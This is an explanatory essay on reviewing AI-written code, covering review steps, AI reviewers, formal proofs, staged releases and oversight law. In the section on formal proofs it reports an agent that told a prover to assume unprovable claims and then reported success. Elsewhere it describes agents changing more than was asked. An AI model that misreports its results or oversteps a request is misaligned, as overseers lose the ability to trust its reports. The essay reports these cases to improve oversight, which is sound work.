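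Radiologists have a similar problem. *Inattentional blindness in medicine* (Hults, Ding and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment by Drew, Võ and Wolfe (2013) in which 24 radiologists searched chest scans for lung nodules. The last set of scans contained a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule. Twenty of the 24 radiologists missed it, although more than half of those 20 had looked straight at it.

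A gorilla doesn't matter to a patient, so missing it is not a medical error. Robson and Tangen (2023), in *The invisible 800-pound gorilla*, found that fingerprint analysts missed a large gorilla more often than novices did, which they interpret as skill at ignoring what is irrelevant. More worryingly, in one study that Hults's team reviewed, 33 of 50 radiologists looking for lung nodules failed to report a large breast mass. In another, routine readings missed known lesions in 21 of 60 patients, while two radiologists looking for that type of lesion found at least one in an average of 55.5 of the 60. The evidence is mixed, though, since radiologists who knew which organ a patient was donating still found about as many abnormalities in other organs. Hults and colleagues also caution that most of these studies can't establish why people missed things.

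### The evidence from AI-written code

*From Preventive to Reactive* (2026), a study of 14 coding sessions, comes closest to a replication with AI-written code. Only two participants caught security problems that their task had not mentioned. One noticed that the AI's code took the user's identity from the submitted form instead of the login session, so anyone could edit anyone else's profile. The other asked the AI whether there were further security concerns. The study had no comparison group told to look for security problems, so it can't show how much that instruction would have helped.

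Iannone, Camporese and colleagues (2026), in *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches*, asked 125 people, mostly master's students, to choose between pairs of AI-written fixes. Participants named preserving existing functionality as one of their reasons, but the questionnaire may have prompted this answer, because just before they chose, it had asked them whether each fix preserved functionality.

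AI models also seem to notice more when someone tells them what to look for. In *Broken by Default* (2026), researchers asked models to do a security review of 89 pieces of vulnerable code that the same models had written. The models recognised 70 as vulnerable. The test included no secure code, so it didn't measure false alarms.

### An invented example: a faster account page

This example is invented, including its times and numbers. An online shop has a US store and a Canadian store. Each has 50,000 customers numbered from 1, so both have a customer 1047. Account pages load slowly, and a developer asks an agent to speed up account look-ups.

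The agent adds a cache that keeps each account in memory for ten minutes after someone opens it. The agent uses only the customer number as the key for finding an account in the cache. If US customer 1047 opens her account and Canadian customer 1047 opens his five minutes later, he sees her name, address and orders.

All the tests pass. One looks up the same customer twice and checks that the second lookup returns the same answer faster. Every test uses the US store and starts with an empty cache, so two customers never collide. The pages load faster, as the developer wanted.

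### Write down what must not change

Before opening the diff, the reviewer spends ten minutes writing down what must stay true:

- Customers see only their own accounts.
- A corrected address appears immediately.
- A closed account stays closed.
- Support staff can see what they could see before.

The reviewer still has to do the searching, but the list gives them specific things to look for, which helped in the Braz experiments. They can stop once they have checked every item on the list and noted how. The list works best if the reviewer writes it before reading the code, since someone who has just read caching code will think about speed and memory rather than other consequences.

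The checklist should be short and specific to the change. *A Roadmap on Modern Code Review* (2024), a survey of the research, reports that checklists help with complex reviews but can make simpler ones worse.

### Compare the size of the change with the request

A request to speed up one function should affect one or two files. If the diff also edits the login code or removes a setting, the reviewer should find out why before reading further. In a survey by Wu and colleagues, 51% of developers said they had stepped in because an agent changed more than they asked.

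Counting code and tests separately is important. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (Goel, Steenhoek and Hu, 2026) examines successful patches by 18 models on SWE-bench Verified. The median model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the developer's fix, but most of the extra edits were tests and documentation. The researchers then removed each block of code in turn and reran the tests. On average, 11% of an agent's code blocks were unnecessary for passing, compared with about 14% of the developers'.

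Reviewers still need to read those unnecessary blocks. When Goel and colleagues tested them with further inputs, 89% changed what the program did, for example by hiding an error. Asking the agent to justify each part of its diff is easy but not thorough. In their test, the agent found about a third of the unneeded blocks, and about a third of the blocks it proposed to drop were needed.

A small amount of extra code can also do damage. *Adversarial Review* (2026) describes a task that an agent solved with 24 lines. In a second attempt, an AI reviewer asked what would happen if a user called a related function separately. In response, the agent added that function and removed an existing setting, and its 32-line patch failed the hidden tests. Searching for unintended consequences can therefore create new ones. A reviewer who thinks of another case should check whether that case worked before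 the change, and leave any extension to a separate pull request.

In the shop's case, the diff has 45 lines of code in one file and 120 lines of tests, which seems reasonable. The check takes two minutes and misses the fault, because a necessary part of the key is missing and the diff contains nothing extra.

### Read the riskiest parts first

The reviewer should start with the lines that touch personal data, permissions, money or deletion. Review sites usually list files alphabetically, and *A Roadmap on Modern Code Review* reports that files near the top get a disproportionate share of attention. A reviewer who follows the list may reach the payment code last, when they are tired.

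Tests are also worth reading early. *A Systematic Literature Review and Taxonomy of Modern Code Review* (2021) describes an experiment in which people who read the tests first found just as many defects in the main code and more in the tests. For the change here, reading the tests early would show that they all use the US store.

The line that builds the key is the riskiest in the cache because it determines whose account the cache returns. Someone who knows that both stores number their customers from 1 would see the fault at once. This reviewer joined the company recently and doesn't know that, so the line still looks correct after 15 minutes.

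### Trace what else uses the changed code

Next, the reviewer searches for every place that calls the look-up function and finds three: the US account page, the support staff's tool and the Canadian account page. The Canadian page passes the store name with the customer number, but the cache ignores the store. The reviewer remembers the first line of the list, checks the database and finds two customers numbered 1047. This step takes 20 minutes and reveals the fault. The fix is to use the store and the number together as the cache key.

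Most code editors can list a function's direct callers in seconds, but the route from a user to the changed code may pass through several functions. DiffTestGen, a tool by Hu, Cadar and Pradel (2026), finds such routes automatically in Python projects. It works backwards from a changed internal function through its callers until it reaches functions that outside users can call. It keeps up to five of the shortest routes and has a language model write tests that follow them.

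Tracing calls misses programs that are connected only through shared data. The warehouse's label printer never calls the address form, but both use the customer's address. So the reviewer should also search for programs that read or write the same data, which takes longer and may mean asking a colleague who knows the system.

### Run the old and new versions on the same inputs

A reviewer who finds a serious fault may want to stop looking. According to the studies Hults's team reviewed, radiologists who find one abnormality are less likely to notice others, and the same may be true of code reviewers. So once the agent has corrected the key, the reviewer uses a secure copy of the database to replay yesterday's 28,800 real look-ups on the old and new versions.

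This comparison works particularly well for a speed-up, because the old version's output is the right answer for every input. Dristi and Dwyer (2026), in *A Differential Fuzzing-Based Evaluation of Functional Equivalence in LLM-Generated Code Refactorings*, had six models make short Python programs faster or simpler, then ran each original and its rewrite on 1,000 or 2,000 generated inputs. Depending on the model, 19% to 35% of the rewrites gave a different result from the original on at least one input. Of the 933 rewrites that did, 202 had passed all the existing tests. The models included GPT-4o and older ones, so current agents may do much better, but the tests would still have the same gaps.

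In the shop's replay, some customers who had just corrected their address saw the old one for up to ten minutes, because the cache keeps the old address until the entry expires. This violates the second line of the list, so the agent also has to clear an account from the cache whenever someone edits that account.

The replay would also have exposed the original fault, but only if it ran the look-ups in their real order with one shared cache. If every look-up had started with an empty cache, the two versions would have returned the same results. The replay also has to be long enough. Suppose the stores are equally busy and every look-up comes from a different, randomly chosen customer. The cache then holds about 100 accounts from each store, and a look-up has a 100 in 50,000 chance, or 0.2%, of returning an account from the wrong store. A full day's replay would return about 58 wrong accounts.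 A replay of only 100 look-ups, starting with an empty cache, would have a 5% chance of returning at least one.

The comparison can run unattended, but a person has to judge the differences. *DiffTestGen* reports differences in 78.2% of 463 pull requests, and many of those differences must have been intended. PatchDiff, the tool described in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025), looks for inputs on which an AI's patch and the developer's fix behave differently. It flagged 260 of 877 patches that had passed their tests, according to *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026). Researchers examined 77 of the flagged patches by hand and judged 22 wrong and 4 right, but could not decide about the other 51.

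Asking the person who requested the change is often quicker. In *Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta*, Becker, Chen and colleagues (2026) generated tests that passed on the code before a change and failed on it afterward. They then asked 41 engineers whether they had intended the differences. Eight differences were real faults, and four of those would have caused serious failures. Engineers said they could dismiss a false alarm in a few minutes. To save computing power, Meta runs the system only on changes it predicts are high-risk.

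Setting up a comparison can take much longer than running it. *DIFUZZI* (2026) automates such comparisons, and its developers built it because their earlier studies had needed substantial manual effort. The shop needs half a day to prepare its first replay and an hour for each later one.

### Test general properties

Real inputs cover only what customers have already done. A property-based test generates new inputs and checks that a general rule holds for all of them. *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests* (Naziri, Qin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a sorting program, whose output must always be in order. Checking the order alone is too weak, because a program that lost half the items would still pass. The test must also check that the output contains exactly the items that went in.

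For the cache, the first line of the reviewer's list becomes the rule that, after any series of look-ups, the account returned has the store and number requested. The chance of finding the fault depends heavily on how the test picks its inputs. Suppose each trial looks up one customer from each store. If the test picks both numbers evenly from 1 to 50,000, they match once in 50,000 trials. Hypothesis, a Python tool for such tests, runs 100 trials by default, so it would have a 0.2% chance of finding the fault. If the test picks from 1 to 5 instead, the numbers match in one trial out of five, and 100 trials will almost certainly find it.

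An agent can write these tests. Naziri and colleagues used one to test ten widely used programs, including the database PostgreSQL, and maintainers have confirmed 65 new bugs. When a program needed extra code to connect it to the tests, writing it took about 30 minutes with an AI's help. In *Agentic Property-Based Testing* (2025), an agent produced 984 bug reports at an average cost of $5.56 each, and 56% of the 50 that the researchers checked were valid. At that rate, each valid report costs about $10, and someone still has to sort the valid reports from the rest. The rule should still come from the reviewer's list, because an agent that misread the request may repeat the mistake in the rule.

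### What the search costs

| Step | Time in the invented example | Does it find the shared key? |
|---|---|---|
| Write down what must not change | 10 minutes | No, but it names the harm |
| Compare the size with the request | 2 minutes | No |
| Read the riskiest parts first | 15 minutes | Only if the reviewer knows how the stores number customers |
| Trace what else uses the code | 20 minutes | Yes |
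| Run both versions | Half a day, then an hour each time | Yes, with a long replay and a shared cache |
| Test general properties | 45 minutes | Yes, with both stores and repeated numbers |

The first four steps take 47 minutes for 45 lines of code, which would be far too long for a change to a button's wording. For most changes, a short list and a quick look at the size of the change will show whether the remaining steps are worth doing. Account data justifies the full search because the shop can't undo a leak by withdrawing the release. For the same reason, releasing the change in stages would limit the number of victims but not prevent the harm.

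### What to add for a trained model

Nobody can read a model's riskiest lines, but the other steps still work. The reviewer can write down what must not get worse, then run the old and new models on the same records and examine every decision that changed. Totals can hide many of these changes. The shop's new fraud model flags 200 honest customers where the old one flagged 100, but it may have cleared 50 of the original 100 and flagged 150 new ones. The change would harm those 150 people, and reading their orders might take an afternoon.

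Results by subgroup show whether the harm falls mainly on one kind of customer. The new model wrongly flags about 2% of honest orders overall. If it flags 12 of 100 honest orders from rural addresses, chance is a very unlikely explanation. Five of 100 would be weaker evidence, because a group that size would have five or more flags by chance about 5% of the time. A reviewer who compares 40 such groups should expect about two false alarms, and can check any suspicious result on new orders.

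Unusual inputs need a separate stress test. The reviewer could try an order with no postcode, a name in another alphabet, a total of zero or 400 copies of one item. Some of these may have no agreed right answer, but the reviewer can still see whether the model crashes or gives a confident verdict when it should send the order to a person. The reviewer can try a few dozen such inputs in an hour.

If the model can also act, for example by cancelling orders or emailing customers, its final answers don't show everything it did, just as a diff doesn't show which files an agent read. The team can run the model in a copy of the system where its actions have no real effect, and log every action it attempts. The reviewer can then look at one example of each type of action and at every rare action. Only 20% of Wu's respondents said they logged or audited what their coding agents did.

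## When AI reviewers, proofs or staged release can replace reading the code

Searching the 45 lines of the account-page change took 47 minutes, and a team whose agents write thousands of lines a day does not have time to do that for every change. Some developers have stopped reading code altogether and rely mainly on a second AI model that reviews the change, a mathematical proof that the code does what it should, or a release that reaches only a few users at first.

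### The argument over reading

The first argument against reading the code is that agents write it faster than people can read it. Osmani points out that review used to keep pace because a senior engineer could read code faster than a junior could write it. Houck reports that at Meta the share of changes reviewed within 24 hours is falling, and that reviewers in some large groups have thousands of changes waiting.

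People also miss much of what they do read. Braz and colleagues told reviewers to look for security problems, and more than half overlooked a password written to a log file. The automated check in Anthropic's experiment blocked dangerous commands at the same rate throughout a session, while the human testers got worse. If reading is slow and catches perhaps half of the faults, people might prevent more harm by spending that time on something else.

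In *Human PR Review Is Next*, Martin (2026) describes how he stopped reading code after years of reviewing it by hand. His starting rule is "I will not read a line of this code". He admits that this isn't safe, but accepts the risk in exchange for the speed he gained when agents took over writing the code. Automated rules block the failures he expects from AI code, such as duplication and bogus tests. Several models then review each change. One gets only the diff, another the whole repository and a third only the specification.

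Martin writes the requirements himself and tries out the finished program as a user would. For a service that reports live football scores, he would check that the scores match the game, that answers arrive within 200 milliseconds and that no passwords appear in the logs. His agents write tests for these points, and he doesn't read the tests line by line either.

Martin's argument depends on bugs mattering less now that an agent can fix them without taking up a person's time. That is true of a bug that somebody notices and whose damage a fix can undo. He also concedes that people learned the codebase and kept up with each other's work through review, and that teams now have to find another way to do both.

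Spinellis makes the opposing case in *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard*, arguing that when an agent writes a change, reviewers can no longer rely on the old safeguard that "if you don't understand the code, you can't contribute to it". Spinellis adds that people overestimate how well they can explain even a can opener, and that AI-written code looks plausible when it is wrong.

This partly supports Martin, because if reviewers can't tell whether they have understood a change, their approval is weak evidence too. But it also exposes a gap in his method, which is only as good as his requirements. Someone who has never read the shop's code may not know that both stores number their customers from 1, and so wouldn't think to require the cache to keep the two stores' customers separate. Testing the account page as one customer would not reveal the fault.

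Martin speaks only for his own work. In *Attempting to reverse engineer code review*, Cate (2026) describes the "software factory", in which nobody writes or reviews the code. Cate points out that in most teams, people and agents share an existing codebase, and considers this the harder case.

### What AI reviewers catch

Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) introduced a tool that sends a team of agents to each pull request. The agents look for bugs in parallel, check their findings to remove false alarms, and rank the rest by severity, but the tool does not approve pull requests. A review takes about 20 minutes and generally costs $15 to $25.

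After Anthropic started using the tool, the share of its pull requests that received substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54%. Engineers marked less than 1% of the tool's findings as incorrect. In one case, the tool flagged a one-line change that would have broken the login check for a live service, and the engineer said they would not have caught it.

Neither percentage is a catch rate, which would require knowing how many faults were present, including those nobody found. The 54% is the share of pull requests that received comments, so a pull request with ten faults and one comment counts the same as one whose only fault was caught. Some of the other 46% may have had no faults. The 1% covers only the tool's reported findings. If changes contain 100 faults and the tool reports 20 of them and nothing else, none of its findings are wrong, but its catch rate is 20%. The 1% may also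 be too low, because engineers may ignore a doubtful finding without marking it incorrect.

A bug in Claude Code shows that several kinds of review can fail at once. In March 2026 Anthropic released a change meant to clear the model's old reasoning once, when a user returned after more than an hour. Instead, the change also cleared it on every later turn, which made Claude forgetful. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, several human and automated reviews, the tests and the staff's own use of the product all missed the bug. When Anthropic later ran its review tool on the same pull requests, Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug when given all the relevant repositories, while Opus 4.6 did not. An AI reviewer that sees only part of the system can miss bugs that depend on the rest, just as a human reviewer can.

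Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) ran a more systematic test in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* They collected 90 agent-written patches for Django, a web framework, all of which had passed the SWE-bench Verified tests. They classed 55 as wrong, mostly because they failed a stricter set of tests derived from the official fixes, and 35 as correct. Three Claude models then reviewed every patch at three effort settings, which control how much work a model does before it answers, for a total of 810 reviews. The models could read the repository and run their own tests, but could not see the stricter tests or use the internet.

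| Reviewer | Wrong patches accepted at low effort (of 55) | At medium effort | At high effort | Average cost per review at high effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 37 | 26 | 25 | 12 cents |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 36 | 33 | 27 | 5 cents |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 43 | 35 | 28 | under 1 cent |

Even the best setting accepted 45% of the wrong patches. False alarms were less common, with 2 to 7 of the 35 correct patches rejected. Suppose a team receives 1,000 patches that pass their tests and 167 of them are wrong, the share Shen and colleagues count for Django. For about $95 in total, Opus at medium effort would reject about half of the wrong patches, but it would also reject about 48 good ones and accept about 79 wrong ones. About one in eleven accepted patches would therefore be wrong.

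The true performance may be better than that. When Shen and colleagues used a model to compare the stricter tests with the original problem reports, it classified 32 of the 55 wrong patches as failing on something the report did not require, and only 6 as clearly failing on something it did require. Opus at medium or high effort accepted just one of those 6, though six patches are too few to establish a rate. Also, 111 of the 290 reviews that accepted a wrong patch described the defect in their comments. A person who reads only the verdict would miss these warnings, so the comments on accepted changes are worth reading.

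Opus could reproduce many of the official fixes from memory, and it accepted wrong patches more often when it fully remembered the fix. It would not have memorized fixes for new private code. Two of the three researchers belong to a project that makes an AI review tool, so they have little reason to make such reviewers look weak.

AI review also may not help developers keep up with their reviews. Murphy-Hill (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, surveyed 2,590 people at a large software company and found no link between using AI for review and less difficulty keeping up with pull requests. The most overloaded developers may be the ones who turn to AI review, which could hide a benefit. Respondents rated other measures as the most useful, including more organisational support for review and moving some of the burden to earlier stages. Vendors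 continue to add AI review products. Smith (2026), in *Claude Ship Takes Aim at the Code Review Bottleneck*, reports that Anthropic launched another set of reviewing agents in November.

### When writer and reviewer share a blind spot

Kerner reports that 47% of the engineers and their managers in the LeadDev survey said their organisations relied on AI agents to review code that the same agents had written. An agent that misreads "over $50" as "$50 or more" when writing code may well misread it the same way when reviewing. Two reviewers who each miss half of the faults will together miss a quarter if they miss them independently, but will still miss half if they both miss the same ones.

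In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) measured how far agents' mistakes overlap. They repeated a 1986 experiment in which 27 people independently wrote versions of a missile-defence program, which tended to fail on the same inputs. Agents wrote 48 working versions, using models from several companies and three programming languages, and the researchers ran each version on a million random inputs. If the failures had been independent, two or more versions would have failed together on about 115 inputs, but they did so on 429.

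The most common cause was a geometry mistake. The program had to decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, and many versions calculated the circle that passes through all three. For a long, flat triangle, that circle is much larger than the smallest one that contains the points. The mistake appeared in all three languages and in code from different companies' agents. Running three versions and taking a majority vote still cut the average number of failures per million from 387 to 131, largely by outvoting the occasional very bad version. Voting can't help when two of the three versions share the mistake. The agents in this experiment were writing code, not reviewing it, but a reviewer who makes the same geometric assumption would presumably approve the faulty code.

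An AI reviewer from another company may notice different errors. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, tested reviewers on 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts written by Claude, with 150 planted errors. Two reviews by Claude found 42.7% of the errors, while one by Claude and one by a different company's model found 56.7%. However, the mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come more from using a stronger reviewer than from using a different one. Song also excluded one set of reviews of uncertain origin and could not fully verify the other Claude records.

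The reviewer's strength clearly mattered in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which gave two models 116 programming-contest problems. The reviewing model could rewrite the draft but not run it.

| Problems solved | No review | Claude Opus 4.7 reviews | GPT-5.5 reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 writes | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| GPT-5.5 writes | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

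Claude's review of its own work fixed three solutions and broke three, while GPT-5.5's review of Claude's work fixed three and broke 13. Letting a weaker model rewrite a stronger one's code can therefore make the code worse, so it is safer to have the reviewer only comment. Claude working alone also solved slightly more problems than GPT-5.5 with Claude as its reviewer, for about half the cost. Using the best available model to write the code may be better value than using it to correct another model's.

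Contest problems state exactly what the program must do, so this experiment doesn't cover misread requests like the shop's. Changing models would not help if the request itself were wrong. Martin concedes that his reviewers "can still all agree on the wrong thing" in that case, which is why he writes the requirements himself.

### What a formal proof leaves to read

A formal specification states in mathematical language what a program must do. A proof checker is a program that verifies each step of a proof that the code meets the specification. If the checker accepts the proof, the code meets the specification for every possible input, which no set of tests can establish. This holds no matter who wrote the code or how clumsy it is. *Modern Software Engineering with Verification Agents* (2026) illustrates the appeal with an engineer who reads a 25-line specification instead of 5,000 lines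 of generated code.

Someone still has to read those 25 lines. If the specification makes delivery free for orders of "$50 or more", the checker will accept the code that implements the shop's request incorrectly. If the specification requires only that a look-up return an account with the requested customer number, the faulty cache also passes, because the Canadian customer 1047 receives an account numbered 1047.

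In *The Prover Is the Judge*, Philipp (2026) had agents write encryption and secure-messaging software along with its proofs, and supervised without writing any code or proofs himself. One encryption scheme took about six hours of supervision, compared with about six weeks for a junior developer on a similar job. The software passed 49,280 separate proof checks.

It still had serious bugs. In its version of SSH, a protocol for secure remote login, the agent swapped two fields in the formula for the encryption keys. Every proof passed and the opening exchange between the two computers appeared to work, but the first encrypted message failed when the software connected to OpenSSH, a widely used implementation. Nobody had specified the order of the fields, so no proof covered it. For most of the collection, the proofs showed only that the programs were free of errors such as overflows, not that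 they computed the right results. An approver told that a program is "proved correct" should ask which properties were proved.

The agent also once told the prover to assume claims it could not prove, and then reported success. Philipp caught this in review. In a later project, described in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (Philipp, 2026), no person read the code or the proofs. Philipp reviewed the specifications, and software then prevented the agents from changing them. The proved programs stopped every planted attack, but the tools that enforced the rules on the agents let attacks through in six places, which were then fixed. Philipp warns that "a wrong specification can be frozen".

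Faults can also lie outside what a proof covers. Ten agents built lean-zip, a file-compression library, and proved it correct. The blog post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how another agent attacked the library by running it more than 105 million times on automatically varied inputs. The agent found no memory faults in the library's own code, but it found that a small malicious file could crash the archive reader, which nobody had proved correct. It also found a memory fault in the supporting software that every Lean program relies on. Lean is both a programming language and a proof checker, and the checker has had faults too. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) demonstrates a bug, since fixed, that made a bogus proof of the theorem appear valid. These faults are not a good reason to read the code instead, because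 someone who read every line of lean-zip would not have found the fault in the supporting software.

A proof can be far longer than the code it covers, though agents now write most of it. Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, used agents to help prove properties of xv6, an existing operating system used in teaching. The system's core has 6,657 lines of code, and the proof has about 1.6 million. The work took 102 days and found 11 bugs in xv6. One result is that if a user types a command to print "hello world", the system can print only that or one of several listed errors. The proof doesn't establish that the system will respond at all, or that one program can't read another's data.

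Proving a whole application is harder still. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, August 2026) found that agents still fell short when asked to build entire proved repositories. Its benchmark also lets an agent prove that a specification is impossible to satisfy, which exposed errors in specifications people had prepared by hand. *Verus-SpecGym* (2026) argues that as agents improve at code and proofs, the bottleneck becomes turning what someone wants into the right specification.

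Some requirements can't be specified precisely. For example, nobody can define a fraudulent order or a pleasant checkout page in a way that a checker could use. Proof works best where a short statement captures what matters, for instance that unpacking a compressed file always returns the original.

### What a staged release can reveal

A staged release gives the new version to a small share of users first. The team watches for errors and complaints, then extends the release or withdraws it.

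Suppose a site handles a million requests a day and sends 1% of them, or 10,000, to the new version. A fault that occurs once in 100 requests will appear about 100 times a day, and the first case should come within about 15 minutes. A fault that occurs once in 100,000 requests will appear about once every ten days, so a one-day trial would have a 90% chance of missing it. By the rule of three, the team needs about 300,000 requests to the new version for a 95% chance of seeing that fault at least once.

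| Share on the new version | Average wait for the first case | Trial needed for a 95% chance of a case |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 days | 30 days |
| 10% | 1 day | 3 days |
| 100% | 2.4 hours | 7.2 hours |

A longer trial at 1% reveals more faults, but most teams will not wait a month. They can extend the release in steps if they accept that rare faults will mostly appear in the later steps, when more customers are exposed.

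These figures assume that the fault is equally likely on every request, but some faults depend on how busy the system is. At full traffic, the shop's faulty account cache would show about 58 wrong accounts a day. A trial version with its own cache and 1% of the traffic would have a hundredth of the look-ups and hold a hundredth as many accounts, so mix-ups would be 10,000 times rarer, or about one every six months. The trial would look perfect, and frequent mix-ups would begin only after the full release.

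The team also has to notice the fault when it occurs. If the old version already fails once in 1,000 requests, a 1% trial will have about 100 failures in ten days even without the new fault, so one more will not stand out. Showing a customer a stranger's account may not trigger an alarm either, because the page loads normally.

Anthropic had this difficulty with Claude Code. The forgetfulness bug and two other changes affected different groups of users at different times, and the company at first struggled to tell the complaints from normal variation in feedback. Its tests also did not initially reproduce the problems. The forgetfulness bug stayed in the product for 15 days. Anthropic has since promised gradual rollouts and soak periods (waiting times that let problems surface) for changes that could make the model less capable.

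Withdrawing a version stops further harm but doesn't undo harm already done, such as sending an email by mistake or showing someone's address to a stranger. It may not even restore the service if the new version has saved records in a format the old one can't read. Other harm is discovered only after the trial ends. If a new fraud model approves payments on stolen cards, the shop may not learn of it until weeks later, when the cardholders dispute the charges.

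If a fault is easy to see and undo, a staged release can work better than reading the code, because real customers do things that no reviewer would think of. The customers who get the new version first bear the risk, usually without knowing it.

### Which changes each substitute suits

Osmani's earlier essay, *AI writes code faster. Your job is still to prove it works* (2026), notes that developers who work alone often read only the key parts and rely on tests for the rest. But Osmani insists that before anyone merges code that touches logins, payments, secrets or untrusted input, a person should consider how someone could attack it and a security tool should scan it. It makes sense to require both for such code, because its faults often go unnoticed and cause irreversible harm.

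| Kind of change | AI reviewer | Formal proof | Staged release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Page wording or layout | Usually enough, with a quick look at the page | Not worth the effort | Suitable, but often unnecessary |
| Ordinary feature on a busy site | Good first check, if someone reads its comments | Rarely worth the effort | Well suited if failures trigger an alarm |
| Speed-up that should not change results | Good first check | Suitable if the required results are easy to specify | Well suited, unless the fault depends on traffic |
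| Encryption, compression or file-reading code | Useful addition | Well suited, if a person reads the specification | Weak, because attackers may trigger faults that ordinary users never do |
| Logins, payments or personal data | Only in addition to a human reader | Suitable for central rules, such as who may see an account | Limits the number of victims |
| Deleting or converting stored data | Only in addition to a human reader | Suitable for the conversion rule | Poor, unless the team can restore the old data |
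| New version of a trained model | Suitable for the training code, but not for the model's weights | Unsuitable where nobody can specify the right answer | Well suited if the team soon learns which answers were wrong |

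## What counts as meaningful review and who answers for an approval

Code that handles logins, payments or stored data needs a human reader, even in a team that otherwise relies on AI reviewers and staged releases. But a click on "approve" doesn't prove anyone read the code. Lawmakers have faced the same problem with automated decisions about people, such as who gets a loan, and have tried to write rules that a token review would not satisfy. Those rules don't cover most software changes, but they are a useful guide to what a reviewer needs.

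### What the law requires

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This right has several exceptions. It also has an obvious loophole, since a company could have an employee click through every decision and say that none was solely automated.

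Regulators issued guidance to keep organizations from using token human review to avoid rules on automated decisions. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) quotes an EU advisory body that wanted oversight to be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture". The UK's data regulator likewise said that a decision doesn't escape Article 22 of the GDPR "just because a human has 'rubberstamped' it". Green examined 41 laws, guidelines and related documents from around the world. None defined "meaningful", but those that used the word suggested that a reviewer must be able to overrule the system, understand how it works, and weigh all the relevant information instead of deferring to its output.

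The UK has since rewritten Article 22. Under section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, fully in force since 5 February 2026, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". The Act doesn't define the phrase either. It only requires anyone judging the matter to consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person. Ministers can specify by regulation which cases count. The data regulator published draft guidance on 31 March 2026, according to the law firm Stevens & Bolton.

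A UK organisation now faces fewer restrictions if its human involvement is found not to be meaningful. The Act restricts solely automated decisions mainly where they use sensitive data, such as health records. Otherwise, the organisation may make them if it informs the people affected and lets them comment, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene.

The test for the intelligence services is much weaker. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process lacks "an opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence the decision". Apparently, a decision would not count as entirely automated even if the official responsible approved everything unread.

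*Article 14* of the EU's AI Act, as published by the European Commission, requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The Act classes these systems as high-risk because of what they could do to people's health, safety or fundamental rights. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Where a system identifies people remotely, for example by their faces, at least two people with "the necessary competence, training and authority" must confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The Act allows exceptions to this rule for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum.

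Article 14 also names automation bias and requires suppliers to enable overseers to "remain aware" of it. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) describe this as a duty to enable awareness. A supplier might try to meet this modest duty with a warning in the manual. Green cites research in which the bias persisted even after people were trained and explicitly told to check the system.

Article 14 does not apply yet. Under the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amendment to the Act, it takes effect on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for those under Annex I, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*.

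### Which approvals these rules cover

Most code merges fall outside all three laws. The online shop's address form is not a high-risk AI system, and merging it is not a decision about a person. A lender's credit model is much more likely to be covered, because refusing someone a loan can seriously affect them.

Article 14 concerns oversight while the system is in use, and the UK Act concerns "the taking of the decision", so even the lender's sign-off before release is not the kind of oversight these laws describe. Suppose a manager approves the credit model in March, and in June it refuses an applicant without anyone looking at the case. On the plain wording of the Act, the March approval does not count as human involvement in the June decision. The lender also needs either someone to review individual refusals or the safeguards for automated decisions.

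### A reviewer with a score and a green tick

The legal texts and guidance suggest that a reviewer needs authority, competence, information and time, whether or not the law applies. The first three appear more or less directly, while time is mostly implied, because nobody can weigh all the relevant information in a few seconds. LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report on automated decisions in the UK public sector, says that review should be "timely, meaningful, and competent". Timely review comes early enough to change the outcome, but the reviewer may still not have enough time to do it.

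Here is how a reviewer fares who sees only a model's 96% score and a green tick from the tests:

| What the reviewer needs | Question to ask | With only a score and a tick |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | Can they refuse, and would the refusal hold? | They have a reject button but no evidence to justify using it |
| Competence | Would they recognise a fault if they saw one? | Perhaps, but they see nothing that calls for their skill |
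| Information | Can they see what could be wrong? | They don't know which customers the model gets wrong or who wrote the tests |
| Time | Could they examine the evidence before the deadline? | They have time to read the score, but perhaps not to open the code |

A more senior reviewer would do no better with the same screen. Software can compare 96% with a threshold, so this approval adds only a person's name to the automated gate. A list of the orders the model misclassified and a note of who wrote the tests would give the reviewer something to judge. They would also need time to use it, and a reviewer with 40 approvals to get through in two hours has only three minutes for each.

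### Rules that assume people can do the job

A reviewer who has all four may still miss serious faults. Green argues that rules on human oversight assume, without evidence, that people can catch an algorithm's mistakes. In the research he reviews, people often rejected good recommendations and followed bad ones. Police in London judged a face-recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they actually were. Judges in several parts of the United States frequently overrode recommendations to release defendants, which inflated detention rates. Explaining the algorithm's output, a popular remedy, sometimes made people trust it more when it was wrong.

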